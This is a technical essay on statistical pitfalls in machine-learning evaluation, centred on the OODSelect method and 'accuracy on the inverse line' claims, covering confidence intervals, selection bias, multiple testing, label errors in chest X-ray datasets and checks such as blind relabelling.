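*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The report, which the US standards agency NIST published as AI 800-3, tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because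 the second comparison must also account for chance in which questions were included.

A model's accuracy on the examples OODSelect picked (benchmark accuracy) is easy to compute, but its accuracy on similar examples (generalized accuracy) has no clear meaning, because OODSelect doesn't define which examples count as similar. A narrow error bar on 50,000 selected X-rays therefore can't be used to infer the model's accuracy on the next 50,000 patients.

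Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate a capability for each system and a difficulty for each question. These models give narrower intervals but require extra assumptions. In the simplest version, a more capable system is more likely to be right on every question. This assumption fails when better systems do worse on some questions. An evaluator who suspects such a reversal would need to add a term that lets the effect of capability differ between questions.

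### Near-duplicates count for less

The standard error formula also assumes that the examples are unrelated. A motion-triggered camera may take five almost identical photographs of one bobcat, and a model that mislabels one will probably mislabel all five. For groups of m related examples, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With ρ = 0.74, 1,000 photographs in bursts of five are only about as informative as 250 unrelated ones.

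That value of ρ comes from language models. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used school mathematics problems made by filling in templates with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. On a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was only about 0.03, so the loss of precision was smaller. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 chosen at random.

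Miller found the same problem in tests with several questions about one passage, where accounting for the grouping made one standard error three times as large. A search like OODSelect may make the problem worse. Near-duplicates have almost identical columns in the correctness matrix, so the search will probably keep or drop them together, and a selected subset may contain fewer distinct scenes than a random subset of the same size.

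### Noise pulls correlations towards zero

A small sample doesn't systematically raise or lower average accuracy. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which describes a 655-image test of whether classifiers notice unfamiliar objects, argues that the number of OOD images affects the precision of its error measure but not the expected value. However, a small sample does tend to bring a correlation across models closer to zero, because random errors in the accuracies blur the trend.

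Salaudeen and colleagues drew random subsets of each OOD set to compare with the selected ones. The table gives the Pearson correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the random subsets.

| OOD set | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| PACS | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
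| Terra Incognita | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| VLCS | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation reached 0.86 at 5,000 images and then stayed about the same. Randomly chosen images have no special property that would weaken the trend in small subsets, so the rise from 0.19 to 0.86 is mainly due to noise.

A simple formula reproduces it fairly well. Let V be the variance of the models' true accuracies and r the correlation without noise. If the models' chance errors are independent, the correlation on n examples is about

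r · √( V / (V + p(1 − p)/n) ).

Suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points around 70%, and r = 0.85. The formula gives correlations of 0.23 for 10 images, 0.56 for 100 and 0.84 for 5,000. The correlation is low for 10 images because the standard error is 14.5 points, more than three times the spread between models. The 4-point spread is a guess chosen to fit the data.

This also explains why VLCS needs so few examples. The models tested on it range from very weak to very strong, and even ten photographs can separate those extremes, though they cannot rank similar models. The Spearman correlation for ten random VLCS photographs is only 0.16, compared with 0.61 for the whole set.

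The same noise makes a reversal look weaker on small subsets. The correlation on held-out models was −0.56 for the ten chest X-rays that OODSelect picked, compared with −0.99 when it picked 10,000. So a weak correlation on a few dozen examples is poor evidence against a reversal. A stable result on large random subsets also doesn't show that new data would give the same result. A random 70,000 of the 71,433 X-rays will always resemble the full set because it contains nearly all of it.

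### How many models a correlation needs

Even if the subset contained a million examples, the correlation would still depend on which models someone happened to train. The usual way to measure this uncertainty is the Fisher interval. It converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

whose standard error is about 1/√(N − 3) for N independent models. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval.

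The largest chest X-ray subset, with 55,000 images, has a correlation of −0.46, so z = −0.497. With 100 models, the standard error is 0.102, and z lies between −0.696 and −0.298. Converted back, the correlation lies between −0.60 and −0.29. The number of models changes the picture considerably:

| Models | 95% interval for a correlation of −0.46 |
|---|---|
| 20 | −0.75 to −0.02 |
| 100 | −0.60 to −0.29 |
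| 360 | −0.54 to −0.37 |
| 1,000 | −0.51 to −0.41 |

Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on the chest X-rays and kept 360 of the models for testing. That is enough to show clearly that the correlation is below their cutoff of −0.3, but 100 models might not be.

The paper's appendix calls its uncertainty figures "standard errors over 100 resamplings", but they match Fisher intervals for 100 models. For the correlation of −0.46, it lists 0.14, which is the distance to the lower end of the interval, −0.60. Treating 0.14 as a standard error and doubling it would give an interval about twice as wide as the correct one for 100 models.

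However, Fisher intervals can be too narrow because they treat the models as independent. Many of the 360 models are variants of the same architecture with slightly different settings, and these near-copies reduce the information just as near-duplicate photographs do. The result with separate architecture families is a useful check on this, but it does not show how many independent models the 360 are equivalent to.

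The interval also treats the subset as fixed, so it includes uncertainty from the choice of models but not from which OOD images the hospital supplied or the search through them. The rule for choosing the subset's size adds uncertainty too. On VLCS, the correlation is −0.33 for 800 photographs and −0.28 for 850, so the cutoff of −0.3 falls between them. With about 840 test models, the interval for the correlation at 800 photographs is −0.39 to −0.27, which includes the cutoff. The data therefore show only that the reversal extends to roughly 30% of the photographs.

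### The worst of many groups

Suppose a tester divides a test set into 100 groups of 100 examples, and the model's true accuracy is 80% on every group. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points. The lowest of 100 measurements falls about 2.5 standard errors below the average, so the worst group will have a measured accuracy of about 70% by chance alone. With 25 examples per group, the lowest would be about 60%, and with 10,000 it would be about 79%.

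The simplest remedy is to measure the chosen group again on fresh examples. In this case, its accuracy would return to about 80%. Usually chance and a real weakness both contribute. If the true accuracies also varied between groups with a standard deviation of 4 points, the worst group would score about 66% at first and about 73% on fresh examples. The second figure is the one to report. Without new data, the tester can choose the group using one half of the test set and measure it on the other, though both steps will be less precise.

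Reusing the original measurements cannot reveal the problem. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with coins. If someone flips each of many fair coins ten times and keeps only those that land heads every time, the original flips will make the kept coins look biased, and only new flips will show that they are fair.

Engstrom and colleagues found this bias in ImageNet-v2, a newly collected imitation of ImageNet. The team that built ImageNet-v2 wanted new photographs that people found as easy to label as the old ones. They asked about ten people whether each photograph matched its label, then chose new photographs with the same approval rates as the old. But many candidates were poor matches, and some of those got high approval by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new people about each photograph, approval averaged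 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead.

Classifiers scored 11.7 points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues found that most of this drop came from bias introduced by selecting images using a noisy measurement. After they corrected for that bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the drop remained unexplained.

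### Correcting for the number of groups

When fresh examples are unavailable, a tester can instead demand stronger evidence from each group. Testing 100 sound groups separately at the 5% level would falsely flag up to five of them on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. It sorts the groups' p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most

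k × q / (number of groups),

where q is the highest acceptable share of false flags. It then flags the first k groups. With 100 groups and q = 10%, a single group needs a p-value of 0.001 or less. A group with 70 right answers out of 100, when 80 would be normal, has a p-value of about 0.011. The procedure would flag it only if about a dozen groups looked that bad.

Both *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) use this procedure to check many subgroups of people at once. The latter tests it on 26 simulated groups with only about 38 observations each. It notes that if no group has a problem, every flag is false, so limiting the expected share of false flags is the same as limiting the chance of raising any flag at all.

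Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, applied a method of this kind to COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They divided 6,781 people into 58 overlapping groups by race, sex and age. They flagged groups in which the algorithm wrongly rated people as high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average, while keeping the expected share of false flags to 10%. They also developed bounds that hold for all groups at once, even infinitely many. As in worst-case evaluation, these bounds are much looser for small groups than for large ones.

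Such corrections require groups defined by attributes, so they do not help when a search can return any list of examples.

### What held-out models correct in OODSelect

OODSelect searches through arbitrary lists of images, and it can produce a strong correlation even when no underlying relationship exists. Suppose that whether a model classifies each of 10,000 images correctly is unrelated to its ID accuracy, and that the search uses 1,080 models, the number Salaudeen and colleagues would have used for the chest X-rays. By chance, each image's correlation with ID accuracy will differ from zero by about 1/√1,080, or 0.03. The 1,000 images with the lowest correlations will have an average correlation of about −0.053.

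That looks harmless, but averaging over 1,000 images cancels most of the variation that has nothing to do with ID accuracy. If the images' errors are otherwise independent, the correlation for the subset as a whole is

−0.053 / √(0.053² + 1/1,000) ≈ −0.86.

The correlation would be close to zero on new models. A correlation measured on the models used in the search is therefore almost worthless, and Salaudeen and colleagues are right to report it only for held-out models. Held-out models provide new measurements of the same images, so they can confirm a reversal on those images but not on new ones.

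### A large subset with a small fall

A reversal can pass all these checks and still be unimportant. Suppose that as ID accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, accuracy on 5,000 OOD examples falls from 60% to 40%. If the full test set also includes 50,000 examples that every model gets right, the model with the lowest ID accuracy gets 53,000 of the 55,000 right (96.4%), and the model with the highest gets 52,000 right (94.5%).

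| | 5,000 examples | 55,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the weakest model | 60% | 96.4% |
| Accuracy of the strongest model | 40% | 94.5% |
| Change in accuracy per point of ID accuracy | −1.00 points | −0.09 points |
| Extra errors per point of ID accuracy | 50 | 50 |

As in the earlier five-example illustration, the padding does not change the Pearson correlation of the raw accuracies, because it divides every model's accuracy by 11 and adds the same constant. Neither operation affects a correlation.

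The subset is now 11 times as large, but the reversal causes no additional model errors. Statistical precision doesn't help detect the padding. At 95% accuracy, the standard error for 55,000 examples is less than 0.1 points, so the 1.8-point fall is highly significant even with the padding.

A search for the largest possible subset tends to use such padding once it has run out of examples that better models get wrong.

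Anyone who reports a subset's size should therefore also report the slope, meaning the change in subset accuracy for each point of ID accuracy. Multiplying the slope by the size gives the number of extra errors per point, which is more informative than either alone. This number is 50 in both columns, and padding cannot change it. A simpler alternative is the average subset accuracy of the strongest tenth and the weakest tenth of the models. The tables of Salaudeen and colleagues contain correlations for each size but neither of these figures.

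### "The worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data"

The two percentages Ghassemi gave MIT News in a statement about the best average model match the smallest and largest entries in the paper's list of subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The smallest is 250 sketches from PACS (6%), and the largest is 55,000 chest X-rays, which the list gives as 75% although the correct share is 77%.

At the lower end, the statement is wrong about the ranking, because the Spearman correlation on the 250 sketches is positive.

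On the largest subset, which has 55,000 X-rays, models with higher ID accuracy tend to do worse, but the trend is weak, with a Spearman correlation of −0.32. If both accuracies were normally distributed, the model with higher ID accuracy would do worse on this subset in about 61% of random pairs, and the model with the highest ID accuracy out of 360 would have about a 3% chance of ranking last. On 50,000 X-rays, or 70% of the set, the correlation is −0.87. The model with higher ID accuracy would then do worse in about 84% of pairs, and the model with the highest ID accuracy would usually rank near the bottom.

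A claim about 70% of the X-rays would be easier to defend than one about 75%, but it would still concern the subset as a whole. In the padding example, the best model ranks last on 55,000 examples but makes only 1,000 more errors than the weakest model. Without the slope, nobody can tell how closely the chest X-rays resemble this example.

MIT EECS makes a stronger claim than Ghassemi, writing that the best models did worst on up to 75% of patients. But the data are images, and one patient can have several. More importantly, many readers would think the claim means that three quarters of patients would be better off with another model. The correlations cannot establish that for any individual patient, and the better models are more accurate on the full set of X-rays.

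### Why a larger sample does not explain a gap

A large, precisely measured performance gap between groups can exist even when no model could do better. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for groups of people. Salaudeen co-wrote it, and the OODSelect paper refers readers to it for advice on interpreting results on subsets.

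Suppose the best possible model is right on 95% of clear X-rays and 70% of ambiguous ones, whoever the patient is. In group A, 80% of the X-rays are clear, and in group B, 40% are. The model then scores 90% on group A and 80% on group B. With more data, we could measure the 10-point gap more precisely, but it wouldn't get smaller.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend a second comparison that controls for such differences. The tester reweights the whole population so that it has the same mix of clear and ambiguous X-rays as group B, then compares the model's accuracy on the reweighted population with its accuracy on group B:

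T_B = accuracy on group B − accuracy on the reweighted population.

Here both are 80%, so T_B = 0 and the mix of X-rays explains the gap. A value far from zero would show that something else differs between the groups.

This requires knowing what to control for, and T_B = 0 does not prove that the model is good. T_B is also zero when a model is equally bad at ambiguous X-rays in both groups, even if a better model could read them. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave for future work how to separate errors due to limited data from errors that no model could avoid.

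They also show that results can mislead when the choice of data depends on the labels as well as the inputs. OODSelect's choice depends on both, because whether an answer is right depends on the label. Among 100 X-rays that look alike in every relevant way, for example, 70 might be labeled "No Finding" and 30 "Finding". The best possible model would answer "No Finding" every time and get 70 right, while a weak model that guesses at random would get about 50.

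On the 30 X-rays labelled "Finding", however, the best model scores 0% and the weak one about 50%, so a search for a reversal would pick exactly these 30. The reversal would appear again on held-out models and persist with 30,000 such X-rays, even though the best model uses no shortcut and every label may be correct. Testing on new X-rays with the same appearance would show that the reversal is an artifact of selection, because the best model would again be right on about 70% of them.

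## Wrong labels and spurious features in selected subsets

Wrong labels alone can reverse the ranking of models. Suppose one model in a two-class task recognises the true class 90% of the time and another 70%. On images with flipped labels, correct answers count as errors and vice versa, so the better model scores 10% and the weaker one 30%. Held-out models would show the same reversal.

Not every label in the subset has to be wrong. If a share f of the labels is wrong and a model recognises the true class with probability a on every image, its measured accuracy is

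(1 − f)a + f(1 − a) = f + (1 − 2f)a.

This score falls as a rises whenever f is above one half. Only images on which the models disagree count towards this half. In a subset with 800 images that every model gets right, 80 ordinary images and 120 with flipped labels, the 90% model scores 88.4% and the 70% model scores 89.2%, although only 12% of the labels are wrong.

The effect is weaker with more classes. With ten classes, a model that misses the true class matches the wrong label only about one time in nine, so the two models would score 1.1% and 3.3% on wrongly labelled images. The three OOD sets with the proportionally largest OODSelect subsets all come from two-class tasks. Wrong labels could explain this, but so could spurious features. A weak model that guesses scores 50% with two classes and only 10% with ten, so a misleading feature has more room to push better models below weaker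 ones when there are two classes.

### Faulty questions in language-model benchmarks

When strong candidates miss an exam question more often than weak ones, test designers suspect a wrong answer key. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used this idea to find faulty questions in tests of language models. They start from a correctness matrix and assume that a language model's total score captures everything the test can reveal about its ability. This assumption implies the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer is a sigmoid function of the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty. As in the earlier toy model of skill and difficulty, more able language models are more likely to answer every question correctly. Each question should therefore correlate positively with the total score, and no two questions should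 correlate negatively with each other. A question that breaks this pattern is a candidate for review.

Truong and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 language models on each. They ranked the questions by their average correlation with the other questions, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious ones in each benchmark. In the benchmark where this worked best, the experts confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 (84%).

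Some questions had wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording. In others, the grading program rejected correct answers, such as "$7.00" where it accepted "$7". In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had probably misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct option. In one safety test, models were asked to write a story about a "bird", slang for a woman, who runs a technology company. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better.

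Such flaws can change a ranking considerably. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the language model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top after the test was revised.

A negative correlation does not prove that a question is faulty. Even in the best case, the experts found no flaw in 8 of the 50 questions. Truong and colleagues show that two sound questions can correlate negatively if they draw on different abilities. A spurious feature can have the same effect, since relying on it helps on some examples and hurts on others. Reviewers can use the statistics to choose which questions to check, but they still have to read those questions to judge whether they are faulty.

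### The comparison with the most misclassified examples

To answer the objection about wrong labels, Salaudeen and colleagues compared each OODSelect subset with a subset of the same size containing the examples that the most models got wrong. Accuracy on these hardest examples usually had a near-zero correlation with ID accuracy, while accuracy on the OODSelect subsets had a negative one. They conclude that their method does not confuse spurious correlations with general difficulty, such as label noise.

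For the chest X-rays, the correlation for the most misclassified images is exactly 0.00 at every subset size from 10 to 1,000, as one would expect if every model got all of these images wrong. Every model would then score 0%, and because the scores would not vary, the correlation would be undefined and 0.00 would be a placeholder.

This comparison cannot settle the question. Suppose two X-rays are both wrongly labelled "No Finding", but one shows an obvious pneumonia and the other a faint one. Every model detects the obvious pneumonia and is marked wrong, so that image belongs to the most misclassified set. Only the better models detect the faint one. The many weaker models answer "No Finding" and are marked right, so this image ranks far down the list of misclassified images. OODSelect would favour it, because the better models contradict the label and the weaker ones do not.

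The correlations are not always near zero either. The table gives the Pearson correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the most misclassified examples.

| Examples | Chest X-rays | Camelyon17, hospital 5 | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00 | −0.38 | 0.00 |
| 2,500 | −0.30 | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | −0.40 | −0.44 | 0.00 |
| 7,500 | −0.44 | −0.38 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | −0.37 | −0.32 | 0.99 |
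| 15,000 | −0.22 | −0.15 | 0.98 |

Several of these sets show an inverse line by the paper's cutoff of −0.3. For 5,000 images from hospital 5, the correlation is −0.44 for the most misclassified examples and −0.43 for the OODSelect subset. The rank correlation is −0.63 for the misclassified examples but 0.40 for the OODSelect subset, so only the misclassified examples reverse the order of the models. The paper's claim in the main text that misclassified examples rarely reverse the trend is more accurate than its claim in one caption that their correlation is always near zero.

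On the chest X-rays, OODSelect's correlations are far stronger, between −0.95 and −0.99 for 2,500 to 10,000 images. The comparison shows that OODSelect finds something other than the hardest images, but it does not rule out wrong labels that only the better models contradict.

### How chest X-rays get the label "No Finding"

The labels in MIMIC-CXR, the OOD set for the chest X-rays, come from the program introduced with *CheXpert*. The program searches a radiologist's report for phrases that describe any of 12 conditions, classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into labels. It assigns "No Finding" if no condition is classified as positive or uncertain, so an X-ray gets this label by default if the program misses the only abnormality in the report.

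Labelling programs also mark diseases that the radiologist did not find. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows a report in which a doctor had ordered the X-ray "to evaluate for pneumonia" and the radiologist found no sign of it, but the program labelled the image as pneumonia.

For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the program had labelled "No Finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The error rate did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but the labels were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40. In the smaller check for *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, 26 of 68 "No Finding" labels were correct.

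These checks compare the labels with the written reports, which can differ from what the image shows. For *VisualCheXbert* (2021), some radiologists labelled reports and others labelled the matching X-rays, and their "No Finding" labels scored only 0.38 and 0.29 on two measures of agreement. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, one annotator looked at 735 MIMIC-CXR images and marked 5.9% as "No Finding", whereas 38% of the images in OODSelect's OOD set have that label. The 735 images may not be typical of the whole collection, so this gap is only a warning sign.

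About 27,100 of the 71,433 OOD images have the label "No Finding". If 36% of those labels are wrong, an OODSelect subset of up to about 9,700 X-rays could consist entirely of images wrongly labelled "No Finding", before counting any wrong "Finding" labels. If the correctly labelled images all behaved like the average one, the reversal could extend to about 19,000 images, just under twice as many. Reaching 50,000 would also require many images on which all models do about equally well.

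The balance of labels does little to show whether the largest selected subset contains many wrong labels. If it contained all 9,700 wrong labels and an otherwise random choice of images, "No Finding" would make up about 41% of it. The actual share is 39%, which is too close to rule out many wrong labels. The share would be more informative for a subset of 10,000, where wrong "No Finding" labels could push it towards 100%.

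Some labels may conflict even though nobody has made a mistake. The labels in the NIH's ChestX-ray14 come from a different program than MIMIC-CXR's and use a list of 14 diseases. PadChest's labels come from Spanish reports, and people checked only 27% of them by hand. An abnormality can be on one collection's list and missing from another's, so the same X-ray could be a "Finding" in the training data and "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR. A model that has learned the training definition well will then be marked wrong on more of these images.

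The vision-language models' accuracy on the selected X-rays rose with their ID accuracy, which is some evidence to the contrary. But OODSelect, unlike the method behind CIFAR-10-NEG, has no step for removing doubtful labels. So wrong labels probably contribute to the chest X-ray subsets, but nobody has measured how much.

### When better models agree with the wrong label

Wrong labels do not always penalise better models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used datasets for label errors. They used a model's predictions to flag labels that were probably wrong, showed each flagged example to five crowd workers, and counted the label as an error if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a dataset were wrong, with rates of 0.5% for CIFAR-10 and 5.8% for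 the ImageNet validation set.

For 1,428 of the ImageNet images, most workers agreed on a label other than the original. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 classifiers on these images using the original wrong labels and then the corrected ones. NASNet-Large fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. On the whole validation set, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking.

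The better models had thus matched the wrong labels more often than the weaker ones, the opposite of what happened in the example with flipped labels. ImageNet's training labels contain errors too, probably of the same kinds. A model that fits the training data closely can learn a common labeling mistake, such as confusing one kind of object with another, and repeat it on test images. Northcutt and colleagues suggest this as one explanation. Another is that researchers chose the designs of newer models by their scores on these same labels.

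The way Northcutt and colleagues found label errors may exaggerate the change in model rankings. They flagged ImageNet labels using the predictions of a ResNet-50, so the corrected label was usually that network's answer. Correcting the labels therefore favours ResNet-50 and close relatives such as ResNet-18, and ResNet-50 did rise from 20th place to second. This is the opposite of the bias against reference models that Phang and colleagues measured. Northcutt and colleagues saw a similar reversal among 13 CIFAR-10 models, but they flagged those labels with a VGG network, and their main example compares two VGG networks.

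Choosing which examples to keep can also change how models rank. The 1,428 images make up 2.9% of the validation images that have a clear label. When Northcutt and colleagues simulated dropping correctly labelled images at random until this share reached 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

Whether a wrong label causes a reversal therefore depends on whether the training data contain the same kind of error. Better models may repeat an error that is also in the training data and be scored as correct, but they contradict an error that occurs only in the OOD data and are scored as wrong. The chest X-rays probably contain both kinds. CheXpert, one of the training collections, was labeled by the same program as MIMIC-CXR, so errors that the program makes in both should not cause a reversal, but errors that come from the way one hospital writes its reports could.

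### Noise in the training labels

Wrong labels in the training data can also cause an inverse line if the network memorises them, even when every test label is correct. In one experiment in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. They flipped some of the training labels at random and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. They trained the networks until they made no errors on the training data, then tested them on digits with correct labels and a weaker link between label and colour. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy when few training labels were flipped, but fell as ID accuracy rose when more were flipped.

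The second experiment used satellite images of 30 kinds of site, with an artificial correlation between the region and the kind of site. The researchers gave each training image a noisy label with probability 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks in all.

| Training labels | Do the networks fit the training data perfectly? | Trend in OOD accuracy as ID accuracy rises |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Rising |
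| Noisy | Yes | Falling |
| Noisy | No | Rising, but more weakly |

The planted spurious correlation alone did not produce an inverse line. It took noisy labels as well, and networks that had memorised them.

A network cannot fit a random wrong label using the features that indicate the class, so it has to use details unrelated to the class, which the paper calls nuisance features. Each gets only a small weight, but there can be very many of them. Suppose a linear classifier answers "yes" to any positive score and gives an example a score of 2. It also gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 300 nuisance features. If a shift in the data lowers each of these features by one unit, the score falls by 300 × 0.01 = 3, to −1, and the answer becomes "no".

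This happens only when the shift opposes the weights. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, the inverse line was strongest when the shift directly opposed the weights, and it became a rising line as the shift and the weights became perpendicular. More training data improved ID accuracy but made the problem worse, because there were more wrong labels to memorise.

Such a reversal is a real failure of the models, since they rely on features that should not matter. But it has no single identifiable cause, such as a rock or a chest tube, and checking the test labels would not reveal it. The training labels in OODSelect's chest X-ray experiment are noisy too, so memorised noise could contribute to the reversal there. Researchers could test this by comparing networks that fit the training data perfectly with networks whose training stopped earlier. If only the first group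 shows an inverse line, memorised noise is a likely cause.

### A subset with its own shortcut

Even when a spurious feature does cause the reversal, a high score on the subset does not show that a model ignores the feature. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of cows and camels. In 800, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. In the other 200, the backgrounds are swapped. A search for examples that mislead the usual models would keep these 200.

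| Rule | 800 usual photographs | 200 reversed photographs | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass means cow | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Grass means camel | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Recognise the animal, with 10% errors | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The rule "grass means camel" gets a perfect score on the subset and beats the model that relies on the animal. Selecting the subset removed one shortcut but introduced the opposite one. A team that chose models by their score on these 200 photographs, or trained on similar ones, could end up with a model that depends on the background as much as before.

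Adding 200 of the usual photographs fixes this. On the balanced set of 400, both background rules score 50% and the third model still scores 90%. Scoring each model on its worse group, as WILDS does for some datasets, widens the gap, because both background rules then score 0%. Both remedies require knowing which photographs have the usual background. OODSelect doesn't provide this information, so its users can't balance a subset this way.

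Salaudeen and colleagues recommend also requiring good average accuracy. This guards against the reversed rule here, which scores only 20% overall, but it protects less when the subset is large. If 770 of the 1,000 photographs had reversed backgrounds, "grass means camel" would score 77% overall.

### Do shifted question-answering sets detect shortcuts?

An ordinary OOD set can have the opposite problem and contain the same shortcut as the training data. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* with language models trained on SQuAD, a standard collection of questions that are answered by picking out a passage of text. Earlier researchers had identified several shortcuts that these models use, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question.

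To measure how much a model relies on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's own test questions into those the shortcut solves and those it does not, and calculated how far accuracy dropped from the first group to the second. They did this for five shortcuts and ranked the models from least to most reliant. They then ranked the same models by accuracy on each of five OOD sets and compared the rankings.

They measure agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.70 means the rankings agree on 85% of pairs, and a τ of 0.09 means they agree on about 55%, hardly better than chance. The last column of the table gives the average relative drop in accuracy, which measures how much models trained on each set relied on the shortcuts.

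| Question set | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Reliance on shortcuts after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Three OOD sets did slightly better than the ID test, and two did much worse. A second table in the paper gives somewhat higher figures for TriviaQA (0.87) and AdversarialQA (0.78). Choosing the model with the best score on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean picking one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the most robust model. NewsQA's ranking agrees well with the shortcut ranking overall but not at the top, which matters most when choosing a model.

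Models trained on the OOD sets also learned the same shortcuts. Those trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as those trained on SQuAD. When an OOD set contains a shortcut that also works in the training data, relying on it can raise OOD accuracy. This supports Salaudeen and colleagues' argument that a rising line does not prove that models are free of spurious correlations. However, TriviaQA was among the worst sets to train on and the best for detecting shortcuts, so a set that shares a shortcut with the training data can still be useful as a test.

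The experiment covers one task, a few models and only shortcuts that were already known. But dividing questions by whether a shortcut applies does not depend on the models' answers, so unlike searching the correctness matrix, it does not tend to select questions where the better models' answers differ from the labels.

### Checks on the cause of a reversal

In **blind relabelling**, experts label equal random samples of selected and unselected images in mixed order, without seeing the original labels, the models' answers or which group an image belongs to. The unselected sample is essential because unselected images can also have wrong labels. When experts reviewed 1,000 ImageNet images that Northcutt and colleagues' program had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels. If 30% of 200 selected images and 14% of 200 unselected ones had wrong labels, the difference would be 16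 points with a standard error of 4, enough to show that the search favours wrong labels.

The researchers then recalculate each model's accuracy with the new labels. If wrong labels caused the reversal, accuracy on the relabelled images should rise with ID accuracy. In the opening example, the two models would go from 10% and 30% to 90% and 70%. If the inverse line remains, the models are the cause. The experts on ImageNet took 67 seconds per label, so three experts could each label 400 images in about 22 hours of combined work, though X-rays may take longer.

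For chest X-rays, the experts should look at the images as well as the reports. Even then, they would reject some true labels, because a patient may have a condition that later tests confirmed but that is invisible on the X-ray. Relabelling can establish whether the image supports the label, which is what matters for judging a model whose only input is the image.

Researchers can test a suspected spurious feature by editing it. Suppose they think a rock makes classifiers mistake coyotes for bobcats. They can remove the rock from selected photographs and leave the coyote unchanged. If the better models rely on the rock more, their accuracy should improve most. Adding the rock to unselected coyote photographs should cause new errors. As a control, the researchers should also edit an unimportant part of each photograph, such as a patch of ground the same size, because any visible alteration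 might confuse a classifier.

If the label is wrong instead, and a photograph labeled "coyote" really shows a bobcat, a good model will probably still answer "bobcat" after the rock is removed. This check requires a feature that someone can name and change without altering the true class, which is easier for a rock than for a subtle pattern in tissue images. When editing is impractical, researchers can divide all the OOD images by the suspected feature, as Štefánik and colleagues did with questions.

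**Scoring the unselected remainder.** A new method may do better on a selected subset because it no longer uses a misleading feature, because it has learned the opposite shortcut, or because it agrees with more of the wrong labels. The remainder helps to tell these apart, and its score follows from two others. If the subset makes up a share q of the OOD set, then

accuracy on the remainder = (accuracy on the full set − q × accuracy on the subset) / (1 − q).

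Suppose the subset is 20% of the data, and a new method raises accuracy on it from 40% to 60% while accuracy on the full set falls from 75% to 70%. Accuracy on the remaining images has then dropped from about 84% to 72.5%. Such a large drop suggests that the method uses an opposite shortcut or agrees with wrong labels. A method that had only stopped using a misleading feature would also lose some accuracy on the remaining images, because the feature predicted the right label for many of them, but it should lose less.

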